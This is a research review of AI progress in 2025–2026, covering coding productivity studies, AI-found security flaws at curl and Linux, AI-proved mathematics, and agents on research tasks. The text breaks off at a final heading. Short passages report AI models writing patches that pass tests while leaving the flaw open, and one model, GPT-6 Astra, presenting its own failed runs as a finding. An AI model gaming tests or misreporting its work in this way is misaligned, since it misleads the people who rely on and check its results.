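Microsoft's engineers already had AI in their code editors, so the 24% is roughly what agents added to older tools. That helps explain why someone who already used AI might still notice a change that winter. But the engineers chose whether to use the agents, and those who started in the first week were probably among the keenest. Microsoft also sells AI tools and owns GitHub.

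More code does not always lead to more finished software. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) found that firms that adopted agents produced 23% more pull requests. They found no clear rise in completed work, and could rule out an increase of more than 12%. Colleagues were taking longer to review the extra code, so review had become the bottleneck.

Counts of code can exaggerate the gain even more. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR (2026) modelled how to convert the increase in code into a gain in productivity. In the simplest version, an engineer who produces eight times as much code is 8^*β* times as productive, where *β* is the share of the job that was coding. That is 1.7 times if coding was a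 quarter of the job and 2.8 times if it was half, assuming the extra code is as good as the old.

None of these studies separates the effect of a better model from that of a better tool. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) came closest. It studied the 19 days in June 2026 when US export controls made Fable 5 unavailable and most of its users went back to an older model, Opus 4.8, in the same tool. Hua compared 297 Fable 5 users with 8,908 developers who never used it. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by only an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3.

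That measure could hardly have shown a large improvement, because these developers were already merging about 93% of their pull requests within a week before Fable 5 came out. In a sample that Hua examined, developers had merged 95% of their pull requests themselves, usually without anyone else's approval, so a merge is weak evidence that the code was good. Hua's data on six other model upgrades in 2026 are more informative. In the week after an upgrade, developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests than those who didn't, with an interval from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more. A typical new model therefore doesn't seem to increase the number of merged pull requests much in its first week. It may let people attempt harder changes, as Willison said of Fable 5, but counting pull requests wouldn't show that.

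### Citing the 2025 trial in 2026

The developers in the first trial overrated the AI they were using, but people who cited the trial a year later as a description of current AI were probably underrating it. Becker and colleagues had cautioned in July 2025 that better models might soon speed up developers even in the same setting. Platformer also pointed out that such studies lag far behind the technology, and that METR's developers had mostly used old models.

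Some writers misreported the follow-up, and others missed it at first. *Vibe Coding (2026)*, a research review from August, described the estimate for the original developers as "essentially unchanged", although it had gone from tasks taking 19% longer with AI to 18% shorter. The two intervals overlap slightly, so AI's actual effect on these developers may not have changed. *METR's developer productivity research (2026)* criticised posts that presented the follow-up as proof of an 18% boost, when METR itself had called the data unreliable. In *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, a blogger remembered the first result being "all over the place" but only came across the February update some time later.

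A better reason to keep citing the first trial was that nobody had replaced it with an equally clean experiment. As the tools improved, the trial's result was going out of date, but the trial was also becoming harder to repeat because fewer developers would agree to work without AI. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, or assigning developers fixed tasks instead of letting them choose their own.

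## AI-written security reports in early 2026

In software security too, people still judged AI by its old failures well after the tools had changed. curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, runs in billions of phones, cars and televisions. In October 2026 its founder, Daniel Stenberg, complained in *ignore the slop* that many users still thought AI was flooding the project with reports of invented vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use). That had been true a year earlier, but he wrote that such reports had practically disappeared since the spring.

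### False reports and the end of curl's bounty

From 2019 curl paid people who reported real vulnerabilities, most recently between $500 and $10,000 each. By October 2024 it had received 477 reports, of which about 15% described real vulnerabilities (Stenberg, 2024, *curl bug-bounty stats*). In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg put the share for the first half of 2025 at about 5% and classed about a fifth of that year's reports as "AI slop". Excluding those would raise the share only to about 6%, so the other reports must have got worse too. Stenberg suspected that AI had helped with many of them, but he couldn't tell which.

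Some of the false reports looked convincing. One from May 2025 came with a test set-up and the output of a debugging session, but Brockmeier (2026) recounts in *Open source security in spite of AI* that the output was fake and that the function supposedly at fault did not exist in curl. Stenberg tried asking people to declare their use of AI, banning them and shaming them in public. Curl ended the bounty on 1 February 2026, but three days later Stenberg saw little sign that ending it had helped.

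By then AI tools had been finding real flaws in curl for about six months. The first accurate report came in August 2025 from Google's Big Sleep team. In September a researcher, Joshua Rogers, sent a list of over 200 possible problems, found mostly with an AI analyser called ZeroPath, and curl's developers made about 50 fixes from it. So the tools were already useful while most people who sent in AI-written reports were wasting the developers' time. Stenberg attributed the difference to whether a competent person used a good tool and checked its output.

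### The switch

In an interview in late March 2026, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer of the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), said he had found the early AI reports funny rather than worrying. "Something happened a month ago, and the world switched," he said, in a passage that Willison reposted. He said every open-source project was now getting real and good reports made with AI.

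When asked for the cause, he said "Nobody seems to know why", PC Gamer reported. He guessed that either a lot of tools had got much better or people had started looking. He had also tried a tool himself, with what he called a really stupid prompt. It returned 60 problems with a fix for each. Two-thirds of the fixes were right, and the rest were wrong but pointed to problems that were more or less real.

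Willy Tarreau, who helps handle the kernel's private security list, gave figures in a comment that Willison also reposted. The list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. In 2025 it received perhaps ten a week, and the increase was all slop. From the start of 2026 it received five to ten a day, most of them correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers. Even if the list received only five reports each weekday and just over half were correct, it was getting about four times as many correct reports as the total it had received two years earlier.

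The change came to curl in March. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate and that 15% to 16% of them described real vulnerabilities, about the same share as before AI. Many more of the remaining reports than before described real bugs that were not security problems. When he asked on social media, people from more than two dozen other projects said they had seen the same trend, though those who had not seen it had less reason to answer.

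Tarreau's "most of them correct" and Stenberg's 15% are compatible, since a report can correctly identify a bug but wrongly label it a vulnerability. In May, Tarreau proposed new kernel documentation to distinguish vulnerabilities from other bugs, writing that most of what automated tools found should be submitted as ordinary bug reports (Tarreau 2026, *Documentation*).

The maintainers disagree about when the reports improved. Kroah-Hartman's "a month ago" means late February, Stenberg says March, and Tarreau says the start of the year. In a discussion started by hanno (2026), a developer of the Linux component systemd said that report quality had risen sharply in late 2025. The change may have felt abrupt at each project, but it seems to have taken three or four months across all of them.

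### Better reports or more people looking?

The best measure of progress in this field comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) applies the time-horizon method to tasks in which a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained test systems. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes with a fixed limit on how much text it could process.

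In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. At that rate the horizon would have a little more than tripled between July 2025, when Stenberg was complaining about slop, and March 2026. A gain that large could have moved many reports from useless to useful without any break in the trend.

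Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, broke the trend. They succeeded at nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, and only six of its tasks would take a person eight hours or more, so AISI could not say exactly how far ahead the models were or whether a faster trend had begun. But both were spring models, and Anthropic did not announce Mythos until April, so they can't explain why outsiders were sending better reports in February. Claude Opus 4.6, released in early February, fits the date better. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that it found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them serious. Even Opus 4.6 came too late to explain the rise that Tarreau saw in January.

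AISI's test also gives the same score to a model that invents a flaw and a model that finds nothing, because both fail the task. That difference mattered most to maintainers, for whom an invented flaw is much worse. The quality of reports could therefore have improved much faster or slower than the horizon did.

Strong evidence supports Kroah-Hartman's other guess, that more people had started looking. Tarreau was seeing duplicate reports every day, which he said had never happened before. In May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people kept finding the same things with the same tools. Such bugs often arrived from several researchers on the same day, according to the kernel's new documentation, cited in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. Duplicates on that scale are hard to explain unless many people were searching the same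 code.

More searchers would raise the number of reports, though, without making a larger share of them correct. In 2025 more people looked, and the correct share fell. The new reporters may have been more skilled. hanno mentioned companies whose tools demonstrated the flaw and sometimes provided a fix. The end of curl's bounty may also have driven away people who only wanted the money, but that can't explain the same change at the kernel and elsewhere.

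The threshold explanation probably accounts for most of the improvement in the reports' quality, and the attention explanation for most of the increase in their number. The two would have reinforced each other, because news of good results gives more people a reason to try. The acceleration explanation has less support, since the clear break in AISI's figures came after the switch. Stenberg's experience with Mythos doesn't give it much support either. In May, a Mythos scan of curl reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but after some hours of checking, his team accepted only one, of low severity. He saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than the AI tools curl already used. However, those tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes, so Mythos had fewer easy flaws left to find.

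### Who pays for the checking

In the earlier break-even calculation, the same person wrote the instructions and checked the output, and could ignore a system that wasn't good enough. With security reports, the sender spends a few minutes on a prompt and someone else has to check the result. The smallest reward under curl's bounty was $500, so a report with a 5% chance of being right was worth at least $25 on average to the sender, and one with a 1% chance was worth at least $5. The sender's usefulness threshold was therefore close to zero, and people sent AI-written reports long before the reports were any good.

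Stenberg wrote in 2025 that three or four members of the security team each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report. Some of them had only about three hours a week for curl. If three people spend an hour each on a report, the team spends 60 hours checking reports for every real vulnerability when 5% of reports are right, and 20 hours when 15% are right.

The maintainers of curl also can't ignore AI-written reports until AI is reliable enough to help them. If they discarded every report that looked AI-written, they would miss the real vulnerabilities in some of them and leave curl's users exposed to anyone else who found those flaws. So the maintainers lost time checking these reports while AI was still too unreliable to help them.

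Maintainers also have more work now that AI helps. The team in this example spends six hours a week on checking when it gets two reports a week, the average in mid-2025, and 21 hours when it gets one a day, although each real flaw takes a third as much time to find. By May 2026, curl was getting more than one report a day. Stenberg, who already worked about 50 hours a week, was spending nearly all his time on the reports, and his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time.

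Senders can take back some of the checking. Tom's Hardware reports that the kernel's rules now require a verified reproducer, a small test that triggers the bug. Writing one used to be hard, but Stenberg says it now takes a prompt or two. A working reproducer quickly shows that a bug is real, so better tools may have made reports faster to check as well as more often correct. Maintainers still have to decide whether the bug matters for security, the task at which Stenberg finds AI weakest. In *LLMs and the kernel security process*, his slides for a conference talk, Kroah-Hartman wrote that even the best models are wrong a quarter of the time.

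### More flaws found than fixed

By autumn the main shortage was of people to confirm and fix what the tools had found. In one week of October curl received about ten reports a day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. From 26 October the project handled all but the most serious reports in public so that anyone could help. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, called this part of a survival strategy. The reports weren't all trivial. The curl release of 14 October fixed 22 vulnerabilities, and Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, rated one of them high, only the third such rating since 2021.

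Large companies had similar increases. Qualys' *Microsoft Patch Tuesday, September 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) counts 974 flaws in Microsoft's September update, compared with about 570 in July and 400 in August. By then Microsoft had issued more fixes in 2026 than in 2024 and 2025 combined, according to The Stack (2026). For all software, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security firm VulnCheck, counts 93,450 vulnerabilities recorded in the public CVE catalogue by 9 November. VulnCheck could credit only 442 of them to Anthropic.

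Attackers have so far used few of these flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found first evidence of attacks on 495 recorded flaws in the first half of the year, equal to 1.4% of the number recorded, down from 1.9% a year earlier. For flaws found with AI, the share was 1.3%, or 14 of 1,061. Even with the lower overall percentage, the number of exploited flaws rises if the total recorded grows by more than about 36%. The figures also exclude attacks that nobody has noticed.

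Anthropic's public record shows most clearly the delay between finding flaws and fixing them. Since April the company has run Project Glasswing, which uses Mythos and other models to search important software for flaws. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces the totals for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
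|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers fixed a larger share of the flaws than before, but the backlog tripled. Some of the unfixed reports may be wrong, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without an outside check. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidate flaws.

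VulnCheck compared a much lower figure, 217 fixes, with all 37,966 candidates. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that 217 counts only the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, a detailed list that lags behind the total of 629. The comparison is also unfair to the maintainers, who can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. VulnCheck took the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of one of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the models, so each has a commercial interest in its own reading.

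VulnCheck's doubts about accuracy are harder to dismiss. Anthropic says that outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but that figure includes bugs that others had already reported or that maintainers don't intend to fix. In October it launched a scanner that sends results straight to projects that ask for them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that there were too few people to validate the findings. curl signed up and on 5 November received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email (Stenberg, *curl on OSS-Scanner*, 2026). Of the first 34 that VulnCheck followed, curl had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, accepted six as minor ones and not yet decided on nine. It had therefore accepted about one in four of those it had decided on, which is better than for the reports it usually gets but far below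 94%.

AI could help clear the backlog by writing fixes, but its fixes often failed in one test on hard cases. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six complex, high-impact vulnerabilities. They counted a fix as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and didn't wrongly change how the program behaved. Both models had a low success rate. The models often repaired only some of the affected code, or added a check that satisfied the tests but left the underlying fault in place. Six hard cases are weak evidence about simple bugs, and Kroah-Hartman's quick trial in March had gone better. But a fix that passes its tests and leaves the flaw open takes a lot of work to catch, and that work falls to the same few maintainers.

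## Research mathematics, 2024 to 2026

Formal proofs can be checked by computer, which can spare mathematicians much of the checking that overwhelmed curl's maintainers. This made little difference in 2024, because language models produced few proofs worth checking. That September Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, tried o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In comments that Willison (2024) reposted, he compared working with it to advising a "mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". It could reach a correct solution with a lot of hints, but it made real mistakes and did not find the key ideas by itself. Tao still saw progress, because earlier models had been closer to an incompetent student.

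In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, which was enough for a gold medal. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Willison said the result surprised even many people inside the company, and recalled that AI companies had still been testing models on grade-school sums in 2024. But Epoch AI argued in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything a model had solved. A different set of problems could therefore have led to a much better or worse headline about the same models.

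That month Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, pointed out that good research takes months or years. He thought long-term planning and consistency were among the obstacles for AI, and advised against reading too much into recent progress, amazing as it was (Willison, 2025). A year later, according to AFP, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their models had earned full marks at the 2026 olympiad. By then models had begun to solve problems that no person had solved.

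### The first open problems

The first big announcement of this kind was false. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *AI and Math State of the Art* recounts that the model had found ten existing papers with solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" meant only that he hadn't seen a solution.

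In February 2026, a group of mathematicians launched First Proof, a challenge that gave AI systems a week to solve ten unpublished problems from the mathematicians' own research. OpenAI claimed to have solved six, then withdrew one and said that at least five solutions were probably right, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI said that it is hard to tell whether such proofs are correct without expert review.

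In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* quotes Timothy Gowers, a mathematician at Cambridge, who wrote that no earlier AI proof "has come close" to the standard of this one. Litt, who checked the proof for OpenAI, called it the only interesting result AI had produced on its own so far. People still had to rewrite the proof to make it clear.

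By August there were ten more, on problems whose main question, according to OpenAI, had seen no progress for at least a decade. Henry Yuen, who studies quantum computing, had worked on one of them for a couple of years in graduate school. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) wrote that this batch affected him personally in a way earlier announcements had not. He had never heard of one famous conjecture until AI disproved it, but he cared deeply about several of these problems.

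### From 5% to 97.6% on one test

The best measured record of this period comes from FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. Each problem has a definite answer that a program can check, so a model doesn't have to write a proof. The scores below leave out two problems that Epoch made public.

| Date | System | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
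| July 2025 | Best at launch | about 5% | 2 or 3 of 48 |
| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 6 of 48 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 9 of 48 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 18 of 48 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 of 41 |

The three middle scores come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the last one to 98%.

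Progress looks fairly smooth up to March, with the number of solved problems doubling about every three months. The odds of success rose about elevenfold in the eight months to March and then 65-fold in the next six, which suggests that progress sped up after March. The September score alone doesn't show this, because models would have run out of problems by the summer even at the earlier pace.

Part of that difference comes from errors in the test. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems in June 2026 and removed another seven. If right answers to those 19 problems could not have earned credit, the highest possible score on the old test was about 62%, and GPT-5.4 Pro had already solved about 61% of the other 31. On that assumption, the odds of a correct answer rose 18-fold in the first period and 25-fold in the second. The second rise is still faster,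 but one more mistake by Astra would have halved its odds.

Other changes also make the curve hard to read. From November 2025, Epoch let models write ten times as much. AgentWiki's *FrontierMath* reports that Google's "AI co-mathematician", a system of agents, scored 48% on the old test, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 19%, so organising the work better could matter as much as using a better model. OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark, had the solutions to 28 of the 48 problems. That doesn't seem to have helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 7 of those 28 and 11 of the 20 that Epoch had kept back.

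A nearly perfect score was also weak evidence that a model could solve open problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026 and gave each model a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra settled two of them, or 3%.

### Why a 9% success rate was enough

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 open problems, all by an unreleased model (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). According to TechSpot, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems (*OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026), so it reported solutions or progress on about 9%. It claims full solutions for only 63% of the 372 (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026), which is about 234 problems,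 or 6% of those the model was given.

An office assistant that wrote nine good letters in a hundred would be useless, because the other 91 customers would still need replies. But nobody is waiting for the answer to a problem that has been open for forty years, and a failed attempt leaves the problem as it was. A failure mainly wastes computing time, which Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000 for each result. If failures cost as much as successes, OpenAI spent between $1,700 and $17,000 for every full solution. Once a theorem is proved, nobody has to prove it again, and other people can build on it.

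All this depends on being able to tell successes from failures cheaply. In an invented example, a solution is worth $50,000 and each attempt costs $500. If a complete check by computer costs another $500, trying pays once the model succeeds more than 2% of the time. If an expert instead has to spend two weeks checking each attempt, at a cost of $5,000, the threshold rises to 11%, and a model that succeeds 9% of the time is not worth running. As in the earlier break-even example, a cheap, complete check lowers the success rate at which a model becomes worth using.

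Most mathematicians in this area use a program called Lean for such checks. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a small core program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. AI models can now write both. SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem. This can be quick. The formal statement of OpenAI's most famous October result, which concerned the Riemann zeta function, is nine lines long.

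Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results, while the Xena Project, a blog about formal mathematics, counted about 45%. That left more than 200 problems for which people had to check the argument themselves or wait for a formal version. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and the other two depended on that argument. It repaired or corrected 14 others. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he suspected people would find more errors.

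### What mathematicians had expected

Many mathematicians were shocked by how many problems had been solved at once. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected comments in the first days. Tim Santens had thought of the zeta function result as "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer was stunned to find a favourite trick of his own in the solutions to two very different problems. Xiaolei Wu saw almost all the major open problems in his field, group theory, on the list of solved problems. He had expected this to happen, but perhaps a year later.

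Some people had expected at least part of the October release. Three computer scientists had rushed to publish their own result because of rumours that AI was about to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can't solve even approximately (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*, 2026). The release included that proof.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalled that twenty years earlier even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematical questions with a $1 million prize for each. The week before his essay, OpenAI had published a solution to the one on the equations of fluid flow. Aaronson complained that some people now denied ever having doubted that AI could do this, and named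 some new feat that would really impress them.

Aaronson believed in rapid progress but still underestimated how soon particular results would come. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how, at a dinner on 19 November, someone asked him whether an AI proof of the hypothesis was still several years off. He replied that one shouldn't be sure of such things any more. The next morning he learned that Levent Alpöge had obtained such a proof from Anthropic's models. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. The day after that, OpenAI proved that the time needed to multiply two large *n* × *n* matrices grows as about *n*^(9/4). Aaronson had never expected proving that it must grow faster than *n*² to be much easier than settling P versus NP.

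### How much of the jump came from the release

Much of the shock on 6 October came from OpenAI publishing everything at once. The manuscripts' dates go back to at least 18 September, so the results had been accumulating for weeks. If OpenAI had released each result when it was ready, mathematicians might have seen nearly twenty a day. That would still have been startling, but Wu would not have woken up to find most of his field's open problems solved.

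OpenAI had also tried many more problems. A mathematician posting as theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour that the company had tried about 500 to get its ten August results. If so, the number of results rose 37-fold in two months because OpenAI tried eight times as many problems and its success rate rose about 4.6-fold. The rumour is unconfirmed, and the October list may have been easier. But it suggests how a company's output can grow much more than its model improves.

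Models may also have had unused ability because few people had asked them the right questions. In March 2026, two users got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve an open problem from Epoch AI's collection. Epoch's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that three other models could then solve it at least some of the time. This can't explain October, though, because outsiders couldn't use the model involved.

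Progress itself probably sped up. In May, Litt could point to only one interesting result, and by the end of November AI had settled several of the most famous questions in mathematics. OpenAI's pretraining loss had begun to fall faster in February, and the acceleration Epoch found was concentrated in programming and mathematics. FrontierMath scores are consistent with a moderate speed-up but can't establish one, because scores from before and after June aren't exactly comparable.

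The threshold explanation best accounts for why people changed their minds at different times. Yuen changed his in August, when AI solved a problem he had worked on, and Wu in October, when it reached his field. Counting only complete solutions made the change look more sudden. In October the model ruled out zeros of the zeta function in a quarter of the region where they might have been, a huge advance that still wouldn't count as solving a Millennium problem. Six weeks later the number of solved Millennium problems rose by one. The suddenness is only partly an effect of how solutions are counted, because mathematicians do value a full proof far more than a partial one.

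### Proofs that nobody has read

Some mathematicians doubt that solving problems other people have posed is the most useful part of research. Nicholas Williams wrote in October that mathematicians also have to work out which conjectures are worth making, and that the aim must always be human understanding. Henry Wilton, who cared about more than a dozen of the solved problems, argued that open problems give the field its long-term goals and a way to measure progress. He expected that just checking and digesting the proofs would take months, and criticised OpenAI for not explaining how it chose the problems.

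Proof checkers don't help much with understanding a proof. The AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture came with a Lean certificate, but Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the conjecture for years, told her husband, Aaronson, that the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI's help. She got Astra to pull together claims scattered across it, and found a completely new construction that she called "alien craziness" (Aaronson, *Shtetl-Optimized*). Somebody still has to read these proofs, but AI may make them easier to read as well as to check.

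In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but expected some to follow once people understood the ideas. He also rejected a complaint from the Association for Human Mathematics that mathematicians had not asked for the work. The November results may take longer to understand. The formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, which would take about 200 days to read at one line a second without stopping.

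## Research tasks at AI companies and evaluators

When a model fails to prove an old conjecture, the company that ran it loses little except computing time. But in most research, someone needs the result and has to do or fix the work when the model fails. AI companies now give their agents a lot of this work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) estimates how often agents finish tasks from the company's own researchers without human intervention.

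| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs a finished model for its users.

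In September OpenAI had announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim and the 35% figure can both be true, because the claim is about capability, while the 35% measures reliability on much shorter jobs.

### How OpenAI judged success

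*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the company's first report of this kind, describes its method. An AI agent reviewed records of researchers' sessions and classified the outcomes. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. It has since updated the method, but the figures are still estimates.

Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes may overstate the agents' success rate. Code that crashes has clearly failed, but it may take weeks to find out whether a plan for an experiment was good. If agents do worse on the tasks left out, their true success rate is lower than the published one.

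Requiring that nobody step in has the opposite effect. A researcher might step in just to supply a fact that the agent could not have known. In the six months before the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention.

OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on everything else. If monitoring grows from 10% of the tasks to 40%, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 47%, even though the agents haven't improved. This could well have happened to some extent, because OpenAI listed monitoring among the uses that had grown notably since January.

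People who come to trust agents also give them harder work, which lowers the success rate. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of individual Codex users who asked for at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Grouping tasks by how long they would take a person removes part of the effect on the success rate, but one three-hour task can still be much vaguer than another. The agents probably improved between March and October, since their success rate rose so much in both groups, but nobody can say how much of the rise came from better agents.

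### Epoch AI tests models on its own work

Epoch AI avoided the problem of changing requests by giving every model the same tasks. It chose tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by hand against the requirements it sets for employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round with an average of 65%. It adds that if a person had submitted any of this work, Epoch would have rejected it or asked for changes.

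In November, Epoch published results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's general capabilities index. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

Some of the mistakes would be hard to spot in a finished report. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set the length limit for their responses too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's style to follow. In November, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out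 the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so a person may still need to read a model's work even after another model has checked it.

A model that scores 82% may be able to take over less than 82% of the job, because the easier requirements may account for most of the points and the missing ones may take the most time to fix. It may also rarely pass a whole task. As in the ten-symbol example, a model that meets each of ten requirements 82% of the time, independently, meets all ten only 14% of the time. The number of tasks that AI can take over could therefore stay at zero for a long time and then rise quickly.

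No model had passed any task in the test, partly because Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task. It did so because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch keeps removing such tasks, the models it tests will always seem to fail everything, however much of the work they have taken over. The number of tasks removed would then be a better measure of progress.

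### Evaluation design, philosophy and freelance projects

METR added two tests of judgment to its November update. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

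However, according to the same summary, METR now rates models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The bar was presumably lower than what METR would need to use a design. If so, models improved a good deal over the year without producing anything METR wanted. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

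In paid freelance work, too, AI is improving quickly but often fails. The Remote Labor Index is a set of 240 real projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video, audio and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and $600 per project. Human evaluators count an AI's work as a success only if it is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered.

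In late 2025, when the index was new, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that eight months later Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%, or about 39 projects, compared with six for the earlier best agent. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* says the newer models ran in stronger agent software, so part of the gain may have come from better tools.

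Fable 5's work on these projects would still have disappointed a client about five times in six. A commenter on Hong and colleagues' article noted that in early results, about 46% of the failures were below professional standard and another 36% were incomplete or malformed. Incomplete work is easy to recognise, but spotting substandard work that looks finished takes a closer look by someone who knows the field.

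### Do benchmarks overstate real work thirtyfold?

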